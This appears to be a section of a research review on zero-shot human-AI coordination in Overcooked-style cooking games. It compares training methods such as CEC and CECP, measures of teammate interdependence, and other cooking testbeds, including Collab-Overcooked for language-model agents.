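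The same network could learn all five original kitchens when it trained on them, so it was large enough for the task. Agents trained with PAIRED, the best of the four methods, earned only 6% as much and delivered two or more soups in 14.6% of episodes. Their average fell from 31.5 in medium-sized versions of the other layouts to 4.7 in squeezed versions. With unfamiliar partners on the original layouts, they often did only slightly better than an agent that moved at random.

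### One self-play agent and a vast range of kitchens

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* describes a much more successful attempt. In Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent plays only with a copy of itself, but in many different kitchens. If m is a kitchen and J(π, π; m) the self-play return there, the agent maximises

E_m[ J(π, π; m) ],

the average over all the kitchens that the generator can produce. The generator builds each kitchen as follows:

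1. It takes the walls and floor of one of the five original layouts, without any stations.
2. It places a pot, an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser and a serving window on wall tiles that a player can reach.
3. It adds a second station of each kind on the remaining wall tiles.
4. It places the players, one on each side if the layout has a divider.
5. It turns half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and surrounds each one with extra walls to make a 9 × 9 grid.

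This procedure can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Its placement rules are meant to make every layout solvable, so the kitchens need no repair. The researchers kept the original layouts for testing. Training lasted 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at the reported speed of 10 million steps per minute.

They first tried the idea in a simple game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of an empty grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on who takes which square, so agents from separate runs often choose the same one. CEC agents trained with randomly placed squares and starting positions. They scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a map they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect play.

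In Overcooked, CEC agents from separate runs averaged 130.5 points when paired with each other on the five original layouts. This was more than the self-play, FCP and E3T agents earned in cross-play, even though those agents had trained on the test layouts. The CEC runs might all have settled on the same convention, so the researchers also paired agents trained by different methods. CEC agents did about as well in those teams as agents trained with a population of partners.

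Another 100 million steps of self-play in a single kitchen raised the agent's cross-play score there, but made it worse on the 100 new layouts. Specialising in one kitchen seems to undo some of what an agent learns from training in many.

### CEC agents with people

The user study had 80 participants, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. CEC agents scored significantly higher with people than FCP agents did (p < .001), although only the FCP agents had trained in those kitchens. In the same two kitchens, FCP agents trained elsewhere did badly with people too.

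E3T agents scored higher than CEC agents, even those given 100 million extra steps of practice in the test kitchen, so practice there does not fully explain the lead. CEC agents had the fewest collisions with people, and the researchers suspect that the agents' readiness to give way lowered their scores, especially when the person was following a poor plan. Participants rated CEC agents more highly than their scores would suggest.

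Kang and colleagues object that CEC needs a designer who can change the environment. Their own method imitates such changes on a fixed map by training partners with the reward

R − α × (1 if the new state is blocked, 0 otherwise).

A large penalty α works like an obstacle, and in practice it grows as players get closer to a blocked state. Blocking a vital state, such as picking up a dish, would produce useless partners, so the method gradually blocks such states less often. Its agents trained for 30 million steps, a hundredth of CEC's training, yet beat CEC when paired with human proxies on all five original layouts. This shows that an agent for one known kitchen may not need practice in billions of others, but not which method would do better in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the method had trained on those five layouts and CEC had not.

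### Why variety might discourage brittle conventions

The CEC researchers begin their explanation by contrasting competitive and cooperative self-play. In a competitive game, an agent keeps looking for ways to beat its copy, which pushes both into new situations. In a cooperative game, the two copies stop exploring once they find a plan that works, because neither gains by changing its part alone.

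Training across many kitchens should favour general rules over memorised movements. Walking to the third tile from the left and pressing "interact" earns nothing once the pot has moved, but an agent can still score if it has learned to take onions to a pot wherever it is. Keeping out of a partner's way is also useful in almost every kitchen, which may be why CEC agents rarely collide with people.

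Maps of where the agents walked in Counter Circuit support this account. One self-play agent had learned to circulate clockwise and another counterclockwise, and the two struggled to work together. Self-play agents also seemed to visit at most one pot. A CEC agent spread its visits more evenly, spent the most time near the stations, and could work with either self-play agent. However, the maps are examples from a few training runs, and an agent that wandered at random would also visit tiles evenly.

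The results also fit the simpler explanation that CEC succeeds mainly through wider experience, with better conventions playing a smaller part. In the formal description of CEC, every kitchen has the same states, actions, rules and rewards, and only the starting state differs, so CEC is self-play from an enormous number of starting states. It closely resembles state augmentation on fixed maps, which raised cross-play scores without adding any new partners.

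CEC set the entropy coefficient, which controls the size of the bonus for unpredictable play, to just 0.005. A large bonus can also bring separate training runs closer together, but one this small does not explain the result.

Training on varied maps should help least when two plans remain equally good on every map. A harder version of Dual Destination has two green squares and two pink ones, and the players must choose different squares of the same colour. On new maps with new partners, CEC scored 0.966 in the original game and 0.446 in the harder one. The harder version may also take longer to learn, so conflicting choices may not explain the whole drop.

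### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence of this weakness in a foraging task. Two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there, and the goals move between episodes. Self-play and FCP agents failed when the goals were in new places. CEC agents handled these well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as agents trained with the researchers' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). Moving the goals teaches an agent to find them, but the agent can still form its own habit for choosing between them.

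CEC agents form different habits in Overcooked too. In one Counter Circuit position, an agent stands below the right-hand pot with an onion, facing left. Some agents usually keep walking left, while others turn to face the pot or use it.

CECP uses such differences to train a better partner, in two stages:

1. Several agents learn separately by self-play across generated kitchens, exactly as in CEC. Early, middle and late copies of six of them form a pool of 18 partners, following FCP's use of checkpoints.
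2. A new agent trains with partners from this pool, which no longer learn, again across generated kitchens.

If σ is a partner from the pool, the new agent maximises

E_{m,σ}[ J(π, σ; m) ] − λ · L,

where L is a penalty for failing to predict what happens next:

L = E[ −log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ].

Here aₜ is the agent's own action and zₜ is its network's summary of the episode so far. The network uses zₜ both to choose actions and to predict the next state. If the partner is standing at a pot holding an onion, the network has to anticipate what the partner will do to predict whether the pot will hold one more onion at the next timestep. Training on this prediction task therefore leads the network to encode information about the partner in zₜ, which the agent can use to choose its actions.

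The CEC researchers had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety by training agents with E3T's partly random partners across many kitchens. These agents averaged 28.2 points in cross-play on the original layouts, compared with 130.5 for plain CEC. The researchers suspected that random partners made learning too noisy and that the combination needed larger networks and more training. CECP's partners make more consistent choices, and its prediction task gives the network something to learn even when the agents deliver no soup.

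Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's cross-play scores. But Zhang and colleagues do not report a CEC agent with the same task added, so it is hard to tell how much of CECP's lead over CEC comes from prediction and how much from the partners.

### CECP's results, including games with 73 people

CECP had the highest average cross-play return on the five original layouts, though it had never trained on them. The single-kitchen methods scored lower, even with a separate agent trained for each layout. On 100 more layouts from the generator, those methods failed, and CECP again beat CEC.

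In the human study, Zhang and colleagues assigned each of the 73 participants to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP's five rivals were CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Across the two layouts, CECP's average return was significantly higher than every rival's. The paper shows the returns only in a chart, without exact figures, so readers can't calculate precisely how many extra soups CECP delivered.

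Each person played only one game with each agent, so the comparison between the two agents avoids the repeated-games problem of several earlier studies. But the study left out E3T, the only method that had outperformed CEC when playing with people in the 2025 study, so it doesn't show that CECP is better than the strongest agent trained for a single known kitchen.

CECP also takes much more training than CEC. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps, so one CECP agent and its six partners used 21 billion in total. CEC's scores were still rising when its training stopped, so training it for longer might close part of the gap.

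Zhang and colleagues looked inside the network for signs that it had learned about its partners. A simple classifier could tell from zₜ whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late copy, and its accuracy improved during the episode. The classifier could not do this with CEC's network. When the researchers applied it to games with people, the players it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average.

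The agent's actions also depended on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring position, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually added its onion to the right-hand pot, which was closer, and apparently relied on the partner to bring another. With a weak partner, it more often filled the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. This adaptation is useful, though the researchers say zₜ captures broad skill better than a particular partner's intentions.

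CECP's partner pool was, on average, slightly less varied than those of the other three methods. The researchers gave eight agents trained by each method the same states and measured how much their choices differed, with zero meaning identical behaviour. The average over the original layouts was 0.30 for CECP's partners, 0.31 for FCP's, 0.34 for MEP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. In Coordination Ring, CECP's partners varied much less than FCP's (0.25 against 0.38). These results fit the idea that training across kitchens weakens conventions without removing them. They also suggest that CECP's advantage does not come simply from having more kinds of partner.

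### How new are the new kitchens?

CEC and CECP use the same generator, so their successes are not independent evidence that agents can handle any kitchen. Their training kitchens and the 100 extra test kitchens all take their walls from the five original layouts. The generator rejects a kitchen only if its stations match those of a test layout, so a copy of Coordination Ring with a second serving window would pass. Moving the stations does change the best plan, but the agent has already trained in kitchens with the same narrow loop and dividing counter.

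Ruhdorfer and colleagues, who make this criticism of CEC, retrained its agents and tested them on their own 32 layouts. The agents' average return was 0.46, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED. They describe the analysis as preliminary and give few details of the retraining. Still, a drop this large suggests that CEC's skill may depend on familiar wall layouts.

Their own agents scored low, but those agents trained for less than a seventh as long as CEC's and many of their random kitchens were unsolvable, so the scores do not show that learning from unrelated kitchens is impossible. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) reports better results from a different set of 6,000 small layouts. Its agent outscored the rival methods on five unseen layouts when paired with a program fitted to human play. A more direct test of CEC and CECP would keep one wall plan, such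 as Counter Circuit's, out of training and use it only for testing.

Even success in that test would show generalisation only to new maps, not to new tasks. Every kitchen in CEC and CECP has the same recipe, the same six actions and the same reward for a delivery. An agent that can find a pot anywhere on a 9 × 9 grid may still be unable to learn another recipe or follow a change in the rules. Zhang and colleagues hope for household robots that help different people with many kinds of chores, but their experiments cover only one chore, with different people and floor plans.

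## Measuring whether teammates rely on each other

Nearly all the comparisons so far use the team's return. Carroll and colleagues adopted it in 2019 as "a proxy for coordination ability", because a pair must coordinate well to score highly in these kitchens. But both players receive the same reward, whoever does the work. If a person makes eight soups while the agent stands in a corner, the team earns 160 points, the same as if they had made the soups together. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a milder case, in which people working with an AI partner leaned towards delivering soups and away from filling pots, with no visible change in the team's score.

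In *Who is Helping Whom?* (AAAI 2026), Biswas, Palod and colleagues proposed a second measure, which counts how often one player's action enables a later action by the other player.

### Which kitchens require cooperation

Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, call a problem k-agent solvable if some group of k available agents can reach the goal. A problem requires cooperation if it is solvable but no single agent can solve it. Checking whether a problem requires cooperation is computationally very hard in general, but in a small kitchen, looking at the map is enough.

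One cause of required cooperation is a difference between the agents. In Zhang and Kambhampati's example, each delivery truck can drive in only one city, so a parcel going further has to switch trucks. Similarly, both cooks in Forced Coordination have the same six actions, but each can reach only half of the equipment. The table sorts the original layouts and includes Carroll and colleagues' rough estimates of what one person can earn alone.

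| Layout | Can one player deliver a soup alone? | One person's return in about 1,200 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes, from either side | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | Yes | 150 |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | 180 |
| Forced Coordination | No | – |

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out that the weaker player limits the team's score in Forced Coordination. A strong player cannot make up for an idle partner in this layout.

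A partner can still be very useful when a task does not require cooperation. Zhang and Kambhampati describe extra agents in such problems as a way to improve efficiency, for example by finishing sooner. Whether a task requires cooperation also depends on the goal. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make a single soup alone, but reaching a high enough score within 400 timesteps takes two.

### Translating play into facts and actions

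Biswas and colleagues translate a recorded game into STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, to count how often players rely on each other. Each state becomes a list of what is true at that point, such as "there is an onion on this counter". An action a has three parts: pre(a), the facts it requires; add(a), the facts it makes true; and del(a), the facts it makes false.

An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players, j and i, such that

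add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k).

Player j is the giver and player i the receiver. Read literally, the formula requires the receiver's action to need every fact the giver's action added. The accompanying software requires only one of those facts to match, and it drops facts that have stopped being true.

Suppose Ann stands by the onions in Counter Circuit and Ben stands by the pots, with the long central table between them.

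| Step | Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann puts an onion on the table | Ann holds the onion, the spot is empty | The onion is on the table | Ann holds the onion, the spot is empty |
| 2 | Ben picks it up | The onion is on the table, Ben's hands are empty | Ben holds the onion | The onion is on the table, Ben's hands are empty |
| 3 | Ben puts it in a pot | Ben holds the onion, the pot has room | The onion is in the pot | Ben holds the onion |

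Steps 1 and 2 form an interdependence, because Ben could not have picked up the onion from the table if Ann had not put it there. Steps 2 and 3 do not, because Ben performs both.

Biswas and colleagues call an interdependence constructive if it meets two conditions:

- **It reaches the goal.** The object ends up as part of what the team was trying to produce. Ann's onion qualifies if the team delivers the soup that contains it.
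- **It does not loop.** The giver never gets the object back in the same state, and the receiver did not have it in that state before.

Suppose Ben then puts the raw onion back on the table and Ann picks it up. There are now two interdependencies, one in each direction, and both loop. The first loops because Ann gets back the onion she gave away, unchanged, and the second loops because she receives an onion she held before. Neither exchange counts as constructive, even if Ann then carries the onion to a pot and the team delivers the soup.

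Some loops are useful, though. In an extended version of the paper, Biswas, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2025) describe a nurse in a search-and-rescue task who hands over a medical kit to free up space, then takes it back later and uses it on a patient. Under the basic rule, this exchange counts as a loop. They solve this by adding a label to the kit's state that marks it as temporarily passed on. The count therefore depends on which facts the designer includes in the state.

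The measure also leaves out some forms of teamwork. Two cooks who each look after one pot and keep out of each other's way may never create an interdependence. The measure is designed to detect cases where one action prepares for another, so it mostly misses players giving way to each other, which matters in Coordination Ring. Hidden information, which *OvercookedV2* uses to make players depend on each other, would count only if the list of facts included what each player knows.

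### Agents, partners and participants

Biswas and colleagues tested FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE agents in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. COLE comes from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) and uses information about which agents work badly together to guide training.

The agents played with copies of themselves, a scripted partner, learned human models and people. The human models came from *ZSC-Eval*, and the 2025 version identifies them as the evaluation partners generated for that toolkit. If so, they learned from event-based rewards and not from recordings of people, so the term "human model" fits them only loosely.

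The researchers recruited 36 people aged 18 to 31 from their university. Five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. Almost two thirds of the 36 were unfamiliar with Overcooked. After a practice round with a scripted partner, each person played 16 rounds with different trained agents.

### What happened with people

An offer, which the paper calls a trigger, is an action the other player could build on, such as leaving an onion on the central table. The averages in the data table cover all the games with people.

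| Kitchen and agent | Return | Constructive | Non-constructive | People's offers | Offers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit, COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 6.29 | 60% | 70% |
| Counter Circuit, MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 67% | 82% |
| Counter Circuit, HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 2.13 | 52% | 81% |
| Counter Circuit, FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 58% | 98% |
| Forced Coordination, COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 2.87 | 45% | 38% |
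| Forced Coordination, MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 2.76 | 44% | 40% |
| Forced Coordination, HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 3.08 | 43% | 41% |
| Forced Coordination, FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 3.44 | 44% | 37% |

The paper describes the offer rate as a percentage of interdependencies, but its notation suggests a percentage of all the subtasks a person carried out. Either way, people in Counter Circuit made many offers, and the agents ignored most of them.

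Across the human-AI teams, return and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that return measures cooperation reasonably well where cooperation is required, but poorly where it is optional.

The link in Forced Coordination follows almost directly from the map, since every soup takes four handovers (three onions and a dish). Each soup is worth 20 points, and the teams in the table made between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup. The new measure is therefore nearly the return divided by five in this kitchen, and adds little information.

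In Counter Circuit, the same calculation gives 0.50 per soup for COLE, 0.37 for MEP, 0.67 for HSP and 0.86 for FCP. Teammates therefore relied on each other most per soup in the FCP teams, even though those teams made the fewest soups. A total count partly measures how much a team cooked, and here it ranks the agents differently than the rate per soup does.

### Copies, human models and a scripted partner

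Teams can earn equal scores with different amounts of cooperation, and the clearest example is in self-play. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points when paired with copies of themselves, but COLE averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP only 1.82.

Paired with the human models in the same kitchen, HSP scored highest, with 160 points and 4.5 constructive interdependencies. COLE had more interdependencies, 7.52, but scored only 100 points. In the 2025 version of the paper, which timed how long teams took to deliver three soups, HSP's team was also the fastest. HSP gave its partner only 0.16 useful actions for each one it received, so the partner did most of the helping.

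Some of these figures may be unreliable. MEP's constructive counts are identical in the self-play and human-model tables for both kitchens, which looks like a copying error. COLE's 200 points in Forced Coordination equal ten soups, which require at least 40 handovers, but the paper reports 30.43 in self-play and 35 with the human models.

In the scripted test, the partner always put onions on Counter Circuit's central table, and the agent had to cook them and serve the soup. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and earned 36 points, with 0.60 constructive interdependencies. MEP ignored 76% and earned 43 points, with 0.83. According to the paper, the expected numbers of constructive interdependencies were 4.43 and 6.59 if both players had followed the plan. HSP and FCP accepted no offers and earned no points.

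A preference for working alone does not easily explain the zeros, because an agent in Counter Circuit can make soup without help. Something stopped these agents from cooking at all, perhaps an unfamiliar state or a partner in the way. The problem was visible from the return alone. The problem may be specific to this test, since HSP earned more than 100 points with a scripted onion-passer in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

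### Rewarding interdependence during training

Biswas and colleagues also tried using the measure as part of the reward:

training reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence.

The researchers trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million timesteps with and without the extra term. Constructive interdependence rose steadily in the agents trained with the term, while the task reward stayed about the same. Interdependence barely changed in the other agents. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they report only training curves, not games between the new agents and people.

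The result suggests that agents can learn to rely on each other more without losing points, which would be valuable if people prefer such partners. But the extra cooperation did not raise the score, so working separately may not have hurt the original agents' score.

Rewarding handovers can also reduce performance. *Beyond Partner Diversity* reports that in kitchens with three agents, a bonus for each handover lowered the average return from 105.1 to 48.0 in one layout and from 176.7 to 107.7 in another. In some training runs, the agents kept swapping items back and forth to collect the bonus. Biswas and colleagues' rule against loops would deny them a reward for this. The paper's alternative is to reward an action if it makes a teammate more likely to do something consequential within the next four timesteps. That raised the returns to 155.5 and 195.6.

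### When is low interdependence a failure?

A low count is a problem only if working apart makes the cooks slower. Biswas and colleagues argue that it does in Counter Circuit, where passing onions is the more efficient plan, and that agents miss this plan because of how they learn. Early in training, an agent usually earns nothing by leaving an onion on the table, but it can make progress alone by carrying the onion to a pot. The agents then settle on working alone before they have explored the better plan.

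The map allows a rough check of how much better that plan is, using the same symbols as before:

```
CCCUUCCC
C      C
= CCCC @
C      C
CCCOOCCC
```

A cook who carries an onion from the bottom to the top walks six tiles each way, and the round trip takes 16 timesteps, including turns and "interact" actions. If the cooks pass the onion instead, neither has to walk. The lower cook picks it up, turns, puts it on the table and turns back, and the upper cook also needs four actions to move it into the pot.

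But someone still has to fetch the dish and serve the soup. A cook working alone needs about 60 timesteps per soup, so two cooks who never get in each other's way deliver one about every 30. In the plan that Biswas and colleagues tested, the upper cook spends 12 timesteps on the onions and about 20 on the dish and the delivery, and the lower cook is idle for most of those 32 timesteps. Passing is therefore no faster than working apart when the roles are fixed this way. If the lower cook took over some of the other work, the time per soup could fall towards 22.

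These figures assume ideal play. Real players collide, and passing keeps them apart, which may be why the agents that passed most did best with people in Yu and colleagues' study. Still, the calculation shows that a pair can have good reasons not to pass onions, even in the kitchen best known for passing. Biswas and colleagues do not report the return of the full passing plan, so readers cannot tell how many points the agents lost by not following it.

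Their stronger answer is that partners tried to cooperate and the agents didn't respond. This can be a failure even if the return is high, because the person has wasted effort and may stop trusting the agent. The share of offers that an agent ignores is therefore more informative than the total number of interdependencies.

But an ignored offer is not always a refusal. About 40% of offers went unaccepted even in Forced Coordination, where every soup depends on them. Some items were probably surplus, or still on the counter when time ran out. People also put things down just to free their hands, and in the 2025 version, the human model often picked up soups it had put down itself. The software records an offer in both cases, whatever the player intended.

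Biswas and colleagues accept that some participants preferred to work independently. In Counter Circuit, participants rated the agents slightly above neutral (3.33 out of 5) for responding to their attempts to work together. The researchers take this as evidence that ratings can miss a lack of cooperation. Many participants may instead have been content with a partner that made soup and kept out of the way.

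A low count is good evidence of failure when the human partner clearly wants help and the team loses points or the partner loses time because the agent doesn't respond. When neither player makes offers and the score is close to the best possible, the same count probably reflects a sensible division of work. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the partner intended and how much the pair could have scored by working together and by working separately.

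Researchers can also choose tasks where an agent must pay attention to its partner to do well. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) calls this "collaborative pressure", meaning that the agent's best policy depends on what its partner is like. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a kitchen with three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each player's side. Neither player can finish a dish alone, and both have to choose the same recipe.

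## Other cooking testbeds and the coordination they require

Forced Coordination makes players depend on each other by dividing the equipment between them. Other cooking games do so by leaving players to decide who does which step, changing the kitchen during play, or giving one player information that the other lacks.

The agents in *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) have to work out from watching alone which step a partner has chosen. *CHAOPT* (Bishop, Burgess and colleagues, 2020) uses the commercial game *Overcooked! 2* to study how teams talk under pressure. In *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021), a robot makes sushi with a person and should speak only when a message is worth the interruption. In *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two language-model agents cook together,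 but only one has the recipe.

| Testbed | Can one player do the job alone? | What players see | Communication | People's part | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Too many cooks*, Wang and colleagues | Yes, except in the fully divided kitchen | Everything | None | 45 watched and judged | Dividing subtasks, moving without blocking |
| CHAOPT, Bishop and colleagues | Depends on the level | Everything | Free speech | 9 played with an experimenter | Changing roles as the kitchen changes |
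| Sushi game, Buehler and colleagues | Not always | The whole kitchen, but not the recipes | Robot to person | 14 played with a robot | Remembering recipes, noticing conflicts |
| *Collab-Overcooked*, Sun and colleagues | No | The whole kitchen, but only one has the recipe | Free text and formal requests | 10 played in pairs | Asking for help and giving it in the right order |

### Working out which step a partner has chosen

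Wang and colleagues combined three kitchens with three recipes. One kitchen is fairly open, one has a narrow bottleneck, and a counter completely divides the third. The agents have 100 timesteps to deliver one dish.

Each recipe is a set of subtasks that bring two things together, such as a tomato and a knife. To make a salad, the agents chop a tomato and a lettuce. They can then combine the two before plating, or plate either one first. In the divided kitchen, they have to settle on the same order. If one agent holds the plate, the other holds the lettuce, and neither puts anything down, they get stuck.

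The researchers' method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for every way of assigning agents to subtasks. Two agents and two subtasks give four assignments, including the two in which both agents work on the same thing. Assignments that the agents could finish quickly start with a higher probability. After each timestep, the method multiplies each probability by

∏ᵢ exp(β · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)),

and rescales them to add up to 1. Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) measures how useful agent i's action was for its assigned subtask, and β how reliably agents choose useful actions. Suppose a partner's step is three times as likely if they are going to chop the tomato as if they are going for the lettuce. Even odds become three to one after that step, and nine to one after another like it.

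Each agent then acts on the most probable assignment. If the subtasks differ, it plans a route around its partner's expected position. If both have the same subtask, it plans both agents' actions as a single controller would, then carries out its own part. Through this joint planning, agents discover that they can pass things across a counter.

The formula is the same one used in Boltzmann rationality, which Laidlaw and Dragan criticised for treating each mistake as independent of earlier ones. In these kitchens the partner's goal is unknown, so past actions do affect the predictions. But the method resets its beliefs whenever a subtask ends or a new one becomes possible, so it can't learn that a partner always prefers to chop.

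The table shows the average number of timesteps needed, so lower is better. The mixed pairs combine agents that use different methods.

| Method | Two of a kind | Three of a kind | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Equal starting probabilities, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| No sharing of subtasks | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
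| Own quickest subtask, ignoring the partner | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The last two methods fail in the divided kitchen because they cannot plan a handover. More surprisingly, the first two rows show that watching the partner saved only 2.3 timesteps with two agents, about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. Most of the advantage over equal starting probabilities therefore came from a sensible first guess about who should do what. With three agents, watching saved nearly seven timesteps.

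To compare these inferences with human ones, the researchers showed 45 people six scenes of two agents cooking. Participants used sliders during each scene to rate how likely each agent was to be doing each subtask, making 51 judgements each. Their average ratings matched the inferences of Bayesian Delegation better than those of the other four methods, although it had not been trained on human data. In one scene, an agent carries a tomato towards the counter and might be planning to put it on a plate or to free its hands for the lettuce. After a few more steps, the method rated the plate as more likely.

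The participants only watched. Like an onlooker, each agent in the method updates its beliefs from what everyone can see and leaves out what it knows about its own intentions. The experiment therefore supports the method as a model of how people interpret other cooks, but doesn't test whether it would be a good partner for a human cook.

### Changing roles in the commercial game

*Overcooked! 2* allows up to four players. Every order has its own timer, food left on the heat can start a fire that spreads, a player who falls into a chasm is out for five seconds, and some kitchens rearrange themselves during play. A division of work that suits the start of a level may fail a minute later. Bishop and colleagues, most of them at the US Air Force Academy, wanted this disorder because it resembles conditions on battlefields and in emergency rooms.

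The researchers planned to pair some participants with a person in the same room, some with a person elsewhere, and some with an "autonomous" partner elsewhere. The partner was always a skilled player from the research team, who played the "autonomous" role by using a voice-changing app to pass as an AI, a method known as a Wizard of Oz design. The pandemic cut the study short after nine pilot participants, and only one of them played with the supposed AI, so the study could not compare human and AI partners. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) sets out a plan for that comparison in the same game, with varying workloads.

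The researchers used the pilot to try out new measures. A productive chef action is a useful step towards an order, such as preparing an ingredient, serving a plate or washing a dirty one. Chef role contribution is the participant's share of these actions minus the partner's. If the participant performs 24 out of 40, the contribution is 60% − 40% = 20%.

The number of productive actions was closely correlated with the game score (r = .84), so it adds little information beyond the score. It also left out throwing an ingredient to a partner, a common way to help in this game. Role contribution shows who did the work, but the reason can be unclear. Participants contributed more with each of the first three levels. They may have been improving, but the third level's map alone could also explain the increase, because the players stand on separate rafts and the participant usually had the one with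 most of the cooking equipment.

The researchers analysed conversations for only four participants. About half of what the experimenters communicated was information nobody had asked for, compared with 21% for the participants, who were beginners and asked many questions. Players talked least on the raft level, perhaps because the rafts fixed their roles.

*DuoCook* (2026) uses moving terrain and compulsory handovers to test AI models, which have to locate most things from an image of the kitchen. But a single model controls both cooks, so it has to coordinate their movements but doesn't need to work out what an independent partner intends.

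### Deciding when to speak

In the sushi game, a person and a robot arm press buttons to move ingredients between shared places on a large screen. Buehler and colleagues wanted people to make mistakes, because help is hard to measure in a task that people find easy. The six recipes use several kinds of similar-looking fish and shellfish, and an order takes about 15 actions. The orders show only the finished sushi, so the person has to remember how to make it. The robot can start an order alone, but may need ingredients from the person's store to finish it.

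The robot estimates what the person believes from their actions and their gaze, which eye-tracking glasses record. If they pick up the wrong shellfish, for example, they have probably mistaken the recipe. The robot can then show the recipe, or highlight a place on the screen and what it holds. Because messages are distracting, the method counts each one as 1.5 wasted actions. Suppose a mistake would waste four actions and a message would certainly prevent it. The robot should send the message if there is a 60% chance that the person is mistaken, since this would save 2.4 actions on average, but not if the chance is 30%, since it would save only 1.2.

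This calculation took about eight seconds per step, while people acted every two seconds. Slowing the game down gave people time to think, and they made fewer errors, which were also harder to predict. So the researchers had the paper's first author trigger the messages by hand, following the same principles.

Each of the 14 participants played one game with messages and one without, in random order. They made 587 errors in 8,515 recorded actions by the two partners, and the researchers attributed 481 to false beliefs. Participants improved with practice, so the researchers compared how much errors fell from the first game to the second in each group. Messages significantly reduced errors (p = .014), and people recovered from false beliefs sooner.

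This is evidence that well-timed information helps, but a human expert chose when to send it. When the researchers ran the program on the recorded games, it chose a similar message at about the same time in 74% of the cases where the expert had sent one. It would also have sent messages more often than the expert did. Seven participants readily accepted the expert's interruptions, but it is unknown whether they would have accepted the program's.

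### A recipe that only one cook has

Sun and colleagues objected that language-model agents could finish many supposedly cooperative tasks alone. Their kitchen requires cooperation because it divides the equipment between two agents, who share only a counter. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the pot, oven and delivery point. Only one of them has the recipe, so they must also exchange information, as players do in *OvercookedV2*, though here they use words.

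For baked pumpkin soup, Alice takes seven actions to fetch and cut a pumpkin, put the slices on the counter and add a dish. Bob takes nine more to bake the slices, cook them into soup, fill the dish and deliver it. The agents discuss the work in ordinary language, but a request for help must also list the exact actions wanted so the researchers can score it.

There are 30 tasks in six levels. Each agent pair attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 1.5 times the shortest possible completion time. The last two columns show how often two agents running the same model succeeded.

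| Level | Fewest actions | Fewest collaborative actions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 68% | 98% |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 34% | 82% |
| 5 | 27 | 14 | 2% | 44% |
| 6 | 34 | 19 | 4% | 30% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 12 and 17 collaborative actions for the two hardest levels. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before acting, performed best of 11 models but used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

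To see where a team went wrong, the researchers compare each agent's actions with a list of correct solutions:

score = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n).

Here m is the length of the solution, n is the number of actions the agent took, and D is the number of solution steps it completed in order. With β set to 0.95, wasted actions count almost as heavily as missing ones. For example, an agent might have to fetch tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick it up and place it on the counter. If it does the first three steps and then puts an egg on the counter instead, D is 3 and the score is 0.6. If it completes all five steps but adds three useless actions, it scores 0.78.

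Two further measures use changes in this score. Initiating capability is the share of necessary collaborations in which an agent makes a request that would advance its partner's work. Responding capability is the share in which the partner's response advances that work. Most of the larger models were better at responding than at initiating. To ask for help, an agent has to notice that it can't do the next step itself and work out what its partner should do, while a good request already tells the partner what to do.

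These measures depend on a complete list of good solutions. Such a list is realistic for fixed recipes, but in a more open task, a sensible plan missing from the list would lose points.

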